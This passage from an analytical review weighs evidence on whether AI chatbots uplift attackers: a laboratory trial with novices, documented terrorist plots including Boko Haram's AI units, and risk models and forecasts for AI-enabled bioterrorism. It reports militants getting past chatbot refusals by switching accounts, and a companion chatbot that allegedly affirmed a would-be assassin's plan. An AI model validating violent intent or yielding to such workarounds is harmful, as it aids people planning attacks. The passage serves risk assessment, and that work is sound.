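The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab*, used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study the second core task, the only one on which the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make a choice they could work out entirely on a computer, which is where a language model ought to be most useful.

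Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which put the success rate at the practical stage at 12 in 56, or 21%. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had made a choice that could have worked and combined it with a suitable method, so the success rate at that stage may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

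If better advice had led all 60 to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Relative uplift on that task would have been about 1.8 instead of slightly below 1. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely to be more capable in general, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a substantial effect.

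Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They reasonably expect that future trials could find more uplift, but they tested the newer models' answers, not people using those answers in a laboratory.

Both readings are probably partly right. The mistakes in the second core task were errors in the advice, which newer models should make less often. The preference for video suggests a different problem, which better text alone may not solve. Even with perfect advice on the second core task, more than half of the participants might still have failed at the bench. Repeating the trial with newer models could show which problem matters more. If bad advice was the main problem, participants should improve most on tasks that depend on choices made at a computer. They would start with better plans but still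 fail at the practical stage if the main problem was a lack of practical skill.

Neither reading is a reliable guide to what a real attacker could do. Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work only during the sessions, had no one to ask for help and ran out of time after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might have longer and could practise.

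*From Protocol to Pipette* also raises the possibility that a novice might use AI for the design and leave the practical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Nobody has tested this combination with proper controls. The attacker would need less practical skill but, unless they controlled the laboratory, would again face the risks of relying on other people.

### Trials that take longer than models last

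AI companies released four new leading models during the eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants two of them as they came out, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the AI group's results do not describe one fixed set of models. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended, and are now the main laboratory evidence about models several generations newer than the ones participants used.

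One of the trial's authors discussed this problem in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for such a trial. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are a good guide to what people can do.

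In the author's view, money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such a trial. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model costs little more if everyone in the AI group can use every model. But researchers could not then tell which model made the difference. Comparing models would take a separate group for each, and the calculation above shows how large those groups might have to be.

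The first trial has at least made the next one easier to interpret by providing a baseline. Before it, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. The author suggests that a future rise of, say, 15 percentage points would have clear implications for policy. A repeat trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a rise that large. If 6% of participants finished without AI and 21% with it, the chance of a significant result would be about 87%, calculated by the same method as before.

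No later laboratory trial of similar size seems to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites Hong and colleagues on laboratory work and describes the evidence as mixed. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small test in which novices wrote plans with the company's new model but did no practical work. The company said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

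The UK's AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies, but has published little about them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. The institute also found that by late 2025 models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, which suggests that AI can supply some of the judgement usually gained from experience. But the finding about novices does not show uplift without figures for a comparison group, since five people in the American trial succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with no AI.

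Newer models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave leading AI agents real records from drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to bring out the knowledge they needed. A novice, unlike an experienced biologist, probably could not give that hint.

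This is one reason to run trials with experienced people as well. By mid-2026, nobody seemed to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts. The METR article says such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs closer supervision. It calls for researchers to start testing designs now.

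The author also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good safeguards take months to build. Under this plan, a company might run a model for some months before a trial reveals that its safeguards are too weak. The author thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can still tighten the safeguards, a condition that open-weight models don't meet.

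## What documented plots and attacks show

Police investigations, court cases and interviews with former militants can show whether people who want to hurt others turn to AI, and what they ask it for. A trial cannot show this because its volunteers do not want to hurt anyone. The investigations, cases and interviews leave little doubt that some lone attackers and at least one large armed group have used chatbots to prepare violence. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbots made that violence more likely or more deadly.

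### Plots in Europe and North America

By late October 2026, ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its analysis covers twelve violent plots in which attackers had help from chatbots, and compares them with experts' predictions about misuse. The researchers left out propaganda, which many militants and their sympathisers already make with AI, because they wanted to know whether AI is used to prepare attacks. They write that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

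The eleven plots show that some attackers use chatbots, but they are a small share of the total. EU countries alone reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025 and arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences, according to Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026). The eleven plots are spread over two continents and nearly two years, and even if all of them had taken place in the EU in 2025, they would amount to only about a quarter of the 45 attacks. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher, because researchers can count only those in which somebody has disclosed the use of AI.

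It is not always clear what should count as a plot. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The arrest may have prevented an attack, or the attack may have existed only in conversation, so a researcher could be wrong either to count the case or to leave it out. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager might have used AI to plan it, but two months later the details were still secret.

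*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes an earlier database, covering only 2025, of plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. Some used it to learn about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to making weapons. Some had it create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and some refined their tactics by discussing them with it. Broekaert and Webber note that lone attackers had long sought the same kind of help on forums, social media and messaging apps.

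Both collections deal with planning, and in both, people mostly consult AI as an adviser. However, the collections probably share many cases, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The "surge" in the title also needs careful interpretation, because AI-assisted plots would have become more common as chatbot use spread generally, even if AI made no difference. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots grows from 5% to 30%. The number of AI-assisted plots rises sixfold while the total stays at 100. Police have probably also become more likely to look for chat logs, which would raise the count further.

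In the uses that Broekaert and Webber describe, a person asks AI for information or advice and then decides what to do with it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), which draws on the database and a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, goes too far when it suggests that AI is automating terrorist groups' planning and decision-making.

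### What attackers asked for

*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, by the extremism researcher Kye Allen (2025), lists five cases from 2025 in which attackers or would-be attackers used AI while planning: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a school in Finland and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. The Singapore and Israeli cases fall outside the area ICCT studied, so ICCT's count is not a world total.

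According to ASIS International, the Las Vegas attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police. The 16-year-old Finnish attacker spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates.

The Finnish case shows that an attacker can use a chatbot heavily yet gain little useful knowledge from it, since a knife attack requires little. The months of work on the manifesto may have made the plan feel more serious or kept the attacker committed to it. The attacker may also have kept working on it because they were already committed.

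In the case of a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, CSIS cites a charge sheet that reportedly states that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a device. Even if the allegation is true, the charge does not show how much each contributed. Novices in the American laboratory trial of 2025 rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, so ChatGPT may not have been the main source of instruction.

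### A chatbot that agreed

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For several weeks beforehand he had been talking to a chatbot he knew as Sarai on Replika, an AI companion app. He said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He also imagined himself as an assassin for the villains in *Star Wars* and thought of Sarai as an angel who would join him in the afterlife. Joshua Nair of LADbible reports that Chail received a nine-year sentence.

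The worry in Chail's case is that the chatbot, Sarai, gave him approval. He hardly needed technical advice to carry a crossbow to a castle. According to Allen, the chatbot was too compliant and allegedly went along with the fantasy. A human confidant might have gone along with it too, but might instead have been frightened and told somebody.

The case is famous partly because it is rare. In December 2025, Allen knew of no other confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise themselves towards political violence, although a prosecution in France suggested there might be another. Allen calls Chail's case a "singular edge-case" and wants researchers to look beyond it. Chail had mental health problems, a political grievance and an elaborate fantasy as well as a chatbot, and one case cannot show how much each contributed. The chatbot, Sarai, could have strengthened an intention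 he already had.

Allen also doubts an argument by Jonathan Hall, the former terrorism reviewer, who took the popularity of sex chatbots as a warning that terrorist chatbots could become a new means of radicalisation. Romance with a chatbot is different from recruitment to terrorism, and Allen found little evidence that anyone had built a chatbot to recruit terrorists.

Hall and Allen both found chatbots with extremist personalities on Character.AI. One, which played an Islamic State commander, tried to recruit Hall. Another, modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group to Allen as a place to start. A third, whose name alluded to the Christchurch attacker, claimed to be a thermal camera from the future and described itself exploding into glitter. Their creators may have meant all three as jokes, but the chatbots could still influence a lonely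 user who kept talking to them.

There may be cases like Chail's that nobody has noticed. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Michael Varga, 2026) describes a growing number of violent incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI's role was almost always invisible to the usual counterterrorism methods, such as monitoring social media and running informants. That is a good reason not to be reassured by the shortage of known cases, but it doesn't show that hidden ones are common. Millions of people have used companion chatbots, and even if there were ten unnoticed cases for every confirmed one, this kind of radicalisation would still be very rare among them.

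### AI units in Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a report by Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at Cambridge. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it in July 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a full account of it. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with the Islamic State.

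Former members of both factions said they had used AI before, during and after attacks, to ask about weapons, tactics and their own security and to review what had gone wrong. They named ordinary commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Both factions used AI in a surprisingly bureaucratic way. Each had specialist AI units behind the front line, whose members put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Most ordinary fighters could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions up the chain of command and waited for answers. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight.

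Foreign jihadists taught the commanders to use AI. Former members of the Islamic State faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts and helped afterwards. The other faction got training through different contacts. Juelich thinks knowledge about AI is spreading between armed groups along the same routes as weapons skills and knowledge of drones.

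The group already existed, and it created new jobs so that it could use AI. This does not resemble the strong version of the accomplice argument, in which AI takes the place of a group. The leaders evidently thought the help was worth taking on some of the risks that AI is supposed to remove, since an informer could reveal or an investigator could trace every operator, trainer and subscription.

The units might also protect the group against losing its experts. Broekaert and Clarke recount that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. HSToday suggests that an AI unit makes a capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. This is plausible for anything a chatbot can explain, but less so for the practical skill those engineers had built up by trial and error.

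### How far the interviews can be trusted

Juelich could not watch the group at work, so the study depends on what people remembered and chose to tell her. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they were recalling events from at least several months earlier, and anything they said about training in 2025 was presumably second-hand.

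These accounts also all come from people who left the group. Those who stayed or died might have described things differently. Former members may exaggerate how advanced the group was or play down their own part in it. Technical specialists, who would have seen the most of the chatbots, may overestimate how much AI mattered.

There are still reasons to believe the main outline. Members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, and they seem unlikely to have invented mundane details such as who managed the subscriptions. Juelich held about two interviews per person, which gave her some chance to notice inconsistencies. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 report, she says that she has worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building. In the same report, another researcher,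 Graig Klein, says the interviews support his own findings.

The interviewees are harder to trust on what AI achieved. They credited it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One former fighter said the group had lost many men in a large assault and learned, with AI's help, that it sometimes made sense to send far fewer. But heavy losses are a reason to change tactics even without a chatbot's advice. The AI may have given the commanders the idea, or it may have helped them justify a change they already wanted to make.

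Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it. Some interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the uses of AI they described were conventional.

ICCT overstates the findings when it writes that the study shows how easily terrorist groups can get past all the chatbots' safeguards. According to the interviews, chatbots refused some requests, and members sometimes had to ask the foreign trainers for help or switch accounts. The refusals did not stop a trained group with outside support. That is serious, but an untrained person might have found them a much bigger obstacle. The study also did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

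### The view that militants adopt technology slowly

Before the Cambridge study, most specialists thought militants were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, David Wells (2025) described a "relatively slow adoption rate", with groups experimenting mostly to improve things they already did.

CSIS argues that terrorist groups tend to adopt technology opportunistically, once it is cheap and widely available, because they work under pressure and with little money. A new kind of weapon that fails can waste scarce resources, embarrass the group and expose its members, while familiar methods work well enough. CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

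Broekaert and Clarke studied Islamic State supporters online and reached a similar view. Supporters began experimenting with AI-made propaganda around 2023, but Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that it had enlarged the audience or brought in recruits. In June 2025, the publishers of the Afghan branch's official magazine declared that using AI was a religious duty for every believer, but they soon withdrew the declaration as a mistake. The magazine suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest fashion, but did not discuss planning attacks.

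The Cambridge study contradicts this picture on speed and scope. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP the groups' adoption of AI was "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". If the interviewees' dates are right, foreign trainers were teaching commanders to use AI in 2023, when supporters online had only begun to make pictures with it. Organised training for commanders seems to have come early in Boko Haram, whereas Broekaert and Clarke expect supporters to try a technology first and the organisation to endorse it later.

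The sceptics Broekaert and Clarke may have missed this because they searched the open channels on the Islamic State's main chat server but not the private ones. Groups try to keep attack plans secret, so a search of open channels will turn up mostly propaganda whatever a group does in private. Broekaert and Clarke say that the small number of documented plots reflects what researchers can see. CSIS could not weigh the interviews because its brief came out on 10 July 2026, the date ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives for the Cambridge report.

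The study does little to weaken the sceptics' claim that AI would help militants only modestly, because it does not measure improvement. The sceptics never denied that militants would use AI, and a group can adopt a tool quickly and enthusiastically, and set up a department for it, without getting much better at anything. The interviews also confirm one of the sceptics' expectations, since Boko Haram relied on commercial chatbots that anyone can use.

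But AI's modest effect so far is little evidence of what its effect will be later. Broekaert and Clarke describe technology adoption as starting with clumsy experiments, which lead to refinement, then to a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and finally to a contest with the authorities. Militants' use of the internet began with static websites, and they now depend on it for much of their recruitment. If AI follows the same course, the evidence from 2023 to 2025 comes from the clumsy stage. That evidence also involves much weaker models than those of late 2026.

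Specialists have also misjudged a technology because they pictured the wrong use of it. Broekaert and Clarke quote Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early concerns about drones. Analysts had imagined militants trying to copy large American drones, but the Islamic State adapted small ones. Someone watching for AI-designed superweapons could similarly overlook a commander who gets slightly better advice from AI before every raid. CSIS accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group.

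The fieldwork also covers only one group, which has camps, a chain of command and foreign allies who could send trainers. A three-person cell in a European city lacks all of these. Without comparable fieldwork elsewhere, nobody can tell whether Boko Haram's AI units are typical.

### Why use is visible and uplift is not

A chat log shows what a person asked but not what they would have done without the answers, and collecting more logs doesn't solve this problem. Comparing the success rates of plots that used AI and plots that didn't doesn't solve it either, because the people who choose to use AI are different from those who don't. If beginners use it most, AI-assisted plots will tend to fail because the plotters are inexperienced. If well-organised groups use it most, the plots will tend to succeed for reasons that have little to do with AI.

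Undetected AI use can distort the comparison further. Suppose there are 200 plots, half of which use AI, and that AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Investigators discover the AI use in 80% of the AI-assisted plots that fail, often because a careless conversation led to the arrest. They discover it in only 40% of those that succeed, because successful plotters are more likely to have used a private model or destroyed their devices. They wrongly record the remaining AI-assisted plots as involving no AI.

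| | Plots with AI | Successes | Success rate | Plots without AI | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| What the records show | 72 | 8 | 11% | 128 | 22 | 17% |

In the records, AI would appear to have made plots about a third less likely to succeed, when it had actually doubled their chances. This would be so even though every case recorded as AI-assisted had been reported honestly and correctly.

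Missing cases can also make AI-assisted plots look more successful than they are. Attacks that are carried out, such as the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, get far more scrutiny than plots that collapse in the first week, so AI use may come to light more often after successful attacks. Unless researchers know which kind of missing case is more common, they cannot tell whether to correct the figures up or down.

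A shortage of known cases is weak evidence that AI doesn't help attackers. Hall wrote in 2025 that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown" (quoted by Nair). By then, Boko Haram's commanders were already using chatbots, by their own account, and outsiders knew almost nothing about it. The growth in known cases since then is also weak evidence that AI does help, because more use and better detection would increase the number of known cases even if it didn't.

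### What a record would have to contain

For a single plotter, the most useful records would begin before the person started using AI. If someone had tried for weeks to solve a problem and failed, then asked a chatbot and succeeded the next day by following its advice, the chatbot very probably helped. If they had never tried before asking, the log would show only that they went to the chatbot first.

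Investigators would also need the person's search history, videos and conversations with other people, with dates, to see whether the same advice had already come from somewhere else. They would need the chatbot's refusals too, to see how much effort it took to get the help. An expert in the subject then has to judge whether the advice was correct, and physical evidence has to show whether the person followed it, since an attacker may ask a chatbot many questions and then do something else. In the cyber campaigns that Anthropic reported, the company could watch AI agents do much of the work, but in a physical attack the chat log doesn't record what the attacker does offline.

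Even a complete record of this kind supports a judgement about only one person. To estimate how often AI changes the outcome, researchers need a credible comparison and many cases, including failed and abandoned plots.

An armed group that introduces AI gradually could provide a comparison group. Suppose some commanders receive AI training and others do not. Over the following year, the share of attacks that achieve their aim rises from 30% to 45% among the trained commanders and from 30% to 40% among the rest. The better estimate of AI's effect is 5 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' improvements. A before-and-after comparison of the trained commanders alone would give 15 points, which includes the 10-point improvement the others made without AI, perhaps because the army they were fighting had weakened.

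This method assumes that both sets of commanders would otherwise have improved equally. That is doubtful, because leaders may well have picked the most promising people for training. Fighters without access also received AI's advice through the chain of command, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Still, the method would provide far better evidence than asking former members whether they thought AI had helped. Juelich's interviewees described when some of the training took place, but someone would still have to find out which commanders attended and match them to records of individual attacks, which would be very difficult in a war zone.

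AI companies may also have evidence. Boko Haram's units used commercial accounts, some of them paid, so the companies may have stored the questions and answers, and may still have some of them. If the companies could identify those accounts, they could check former members' recollections against what the group asked, how often the models refused and how good the answers were. These records would not show what Boko Haram would have done without AI, but they could rule out some explanations. If most of the answers were wrong or trivial, for example, it would be hard to argue that they made the group more dangerous.

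## How uplift translates into threat

Premise 7 is that people who wanted to do harm but lacked the means will do more harm once they have AI. Records of past cases cannot test this for the rarest and worst attacks, so researchers break the risk into parts and estimate each one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, an early review by Hooker and co-authors, argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a reliable way to test it. It found that the research of the time was immature and often speculative, and that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Those models are long out of date, but it is still reasonable to ask for such an account.

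The simplest one multiplies three numbers:

- expected successful attacks a year = number of people × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Studies of uplift deal almost entirely with the chance of success, but how much a change in that chance matters depends on the other two numbers.

### A few skilled people and many unskilled ones

Suppose 10,000 people have the skills for some kind of attack and 100 million do not. In each group, one person in a million attempts one each year. AI then doubles the skilled group's success rate and multiplies the unskilled group's by ten.

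| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Attempts a year | 0.01 | 100 |
| Chance of success without AI | 30% | 0.001% |
| Successful attacks a year without AI | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Successful attacks a year with AI | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Without AI, the skilled people account for three-quarters of the expected attacks, even though they make only one attempt a century. With AI, the unskilled people account for most, and the expected rate rises from one attack every 250 years to about one every 60 years.

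Absolute uplift is a misleading measure of the added threat here. It is 30 percentage points for the skilled people and less than a hundredth of a point for the unskilled, but the unskilled account for three times as many additional attacks. No trial could detect their improvement directly, because it would need more than 100,000 people in each arm.

The skilled people also have less room to improve. Even if AI made all their attempts succeed, they would cause 0.01 attacks a year, as many as the unskilled would cause if one in 10,000 of their attempts succeeded. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a sceptical series of essays, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, argues more generally that as a technology spreads, the number of people able to use it may grow thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely that one of them wants a worldwide catastrophe.

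The example assumes that skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to try. Amodei suspects that skilled people are less likely to. Righetti (2025) assumes the opposite in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. Righetti estimates that a biologist with a doctorate is about ten times as likely to attempt a biological attack in a given year as someone with only a science degree, partly because the biologist is more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. If the skilled people in the example tried ten times as often, they would cause 0.03 attacks a year without AI. The unskilled would cause only a third as many, even after their tenfold improvement.

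Both views rest on very few cases. If Amodei is right, spreading ability widely removes an important protection, but if Righetti is right, most of the people AI newly enables would not have tried.

### Chains of steps

An attack usually has several stages, and failure at any of them can end it. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used this idea to ask whether biological attacks are more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. In their calculation, an actor has to pass every step, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. That chance is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. The number of actors falls sharply as power increases.

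They found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though there are far more weak actors. But if an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose, for illustration, that weak actors make 1,000 attempts for each attempt by a strong actor, and that weak actors complete each step of an attack 10% of the time and strong actors 90%. If an attack takes five steps, the strong actor's attempt succeeds 59% of the time, while the 1,000 weak attempts produce an average of 0.01 successes. If it takes only two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, but the weak attempts produce an average of ten successes.

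An AI agent that reliably does one stage of the work effectively leaves the attacker with one fewer step. This has gone furthest in hacking, where agents now handle several stages in a row. Sandberg and Nelson's reasoning therefore suggests that weak actors should become a larger part of the threat in hacking before they do in biology.

When AI helps with several steps but removes none of them, its effects multiply. If an attack has five independent steps and an attacker passes each one 40% of the time, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time.

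- If AI makes the attacker 1.4 times as likely to pass one step, overall success also rises 1.4 times, to about 1.4%.
- If AI does this for all five steps, overall success rises about 5.4 times, to 5.5%.

A small gain on every step can be more dangerous than a large gain on one. Studies that test only one step would miss this danger, and so would a company that dismissed each small gain separately.

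Uncertainty about uplift also compounds across steps. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made novices an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Over five independent steps, the best estimate would become 5.8 times, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to more than 120. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since slightly fewer people completed all three core tasks with AI than without it. One reason may be that the steps were not independent, because the same few able people tended to succeed at all of them.

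Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one limits an actor most. Someone who passes a step 2% of the time could in principle become fifty times as likely to pass it, while someone who already passes 90% of the time can improve their chances by a factor of only 1.1.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) replies to Sandberg and Nelson that one step towards a catastrophic new biological agent is so much harder than the rest that, among actors who intend harm, only the well-resourced could manage it. Montague argues that better AI would not remove that step, because the missing information has to come from the real world. If Montague is right, governments should put less effort into restricting what large numbers of people can do and more into detecting the few big programmes.

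The argument is stronger for unprecedented global catastrophes than for smaller ones. Montague expects existing medical knowledge to help contain known diseases, which is plausible, but an outbreak could still kill tens of thousands of people before governments contain it.

### Which actors gain most

In the near term, AI will probably help most those actors who lack only one important skill. For example, a group that passes four steps 90% of the time each but the fifth only 2% of the time would succeed overall about 1.3% of the time. If AI raised the weak step to 40%, the group's overall success rate would rise to 26%. A novice who passes each of the five steps 5% of the time would succeed about once in three million attempts, and raising one step to 40% would improve that only to about one in 400,000.

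Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, but its biological programme failed. Nobody can know whether good advice would have changed that, though a group with money, staff and time could have acted on advice that would have been useless to a lone beginner.

Novice trials may be the wrong warning sign. People who know a subject can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they may get dangerous help from a model well before a beginner can. If so, a company that waited for novices to succeed in a laboratory would learn about the danger late.

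The objection is convincing wherever the user's judgement still matters, including in laboratory work, but weaker where AI does the work by itself. In RAND's hacking retest, the agents needed almost no expertise from the people instructing them, and on tasks like those, novices and experts become dangerous at about the same time.

Novice trials also measure how far the danger has spread, which expert trials cannot do. Experts are few and many of them already succeed, so their success can add only a limited number of attacks. The number of attacks could grow far more if novices became capable. But trials with experts, and with people who have some relevant training, would give an earlier warning.

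AI adds least to what states can do with known methods, because they already have laboratories and specialists. In biology, it may help them more by making new and worse weapons possible. At a January 2026 workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants thought chatbots could give a wider range of people biological knowledge and help solving problems. Others were more concerned about specialised AI tools for biological research, which may let sophisticated actors do more than they otherwise could.

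A lack of ability isn't the only thing that holds states back. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state programme. If deterrence is what restrains a state, an AI that makes its scientists more productive won't necessarily make an attack more likely.

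Some of the people who ask AI for dangerous help may already have training. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), Anthropic has made public five cases of people who wanted Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins and concealed which country they were in. People who make such requests probably know some biology already, though hiding a location does not show who these users were or what they intended.

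### Whether more people would try

AI could also change the number of attempts. Someone who thinks an attack would take a year and have a 1% chance of working has little reason to start, but might start if they expected it to take three months and have a 20% chance. Because this decision depends on what the person believes, a chatbot that exaggerates a plan's prospects could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed.

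Righetti also estimates that, of those willing to spend one month on a biological attack, about 32% would spend three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. These rough figures draw on case studies of other kinds of plot, a survey of forecasters and, as a check, data on how long people keep to diets and gym memberships. The forecasters also thought that success without AI usually takes a long time. Based on their median answers, 63% of all successes among science graduates would come from people who persist for at least a year.

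Together, these estimates imply that AI would greatly increase the number of successes only if it let people succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up. This partly addresses Amodei's worry about undisciplined loners. An AI that shortens a two-year project to one year helps only the few people who would persist for a year.

The number of people with the motive is harder to estimate. For one toxin, public records contain about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number of people who intend to use it is more than 30 times as high. Motivation also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year during the 2010s. A change that large could easily hide a real effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

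Publicity might start such a wave by drawing attention to a method. But Righetti notes that the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed the world what a virus can do.

Most attackers also have simpler ways to kill. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* tries to explain why biological attacks are so rare by looking at what attackers stand to gain and lose, and says that discussions of AI risk pay too little attention to this. AI makes it easier to learn how to carry out an attack, but it does not make the result easier to control or safer for the attacker.

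When someone switches to a harder method because of AI, the total harm can fall. If a person gives up a shooting for an ambitious plan that AI made look feasible, and the plan fails, nobody is killed. The formula leaves this out because it counts only one kind of attack. A full estimate would subtract the harm that the abandoned attacks would have caused.

### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of expert opinion on biological risk from AI is from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels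 of ability.

The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

| Situation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

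If the yearly risk stayed constant, 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance over ten years, and 1.5% would mean about 14%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should have risen to 1.5% at once. But experts who misjudged how soon AI would match the virologists may also have misjudged how much danger that would indicate.

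The experts' median forecast of the risk was also slightly lower for an AI that actually enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus than for one that scored well on a test, even though the first would be far more alarming. They apparently thought that AI would make the risk several times higher, without distinguishing much between kinds of advance.

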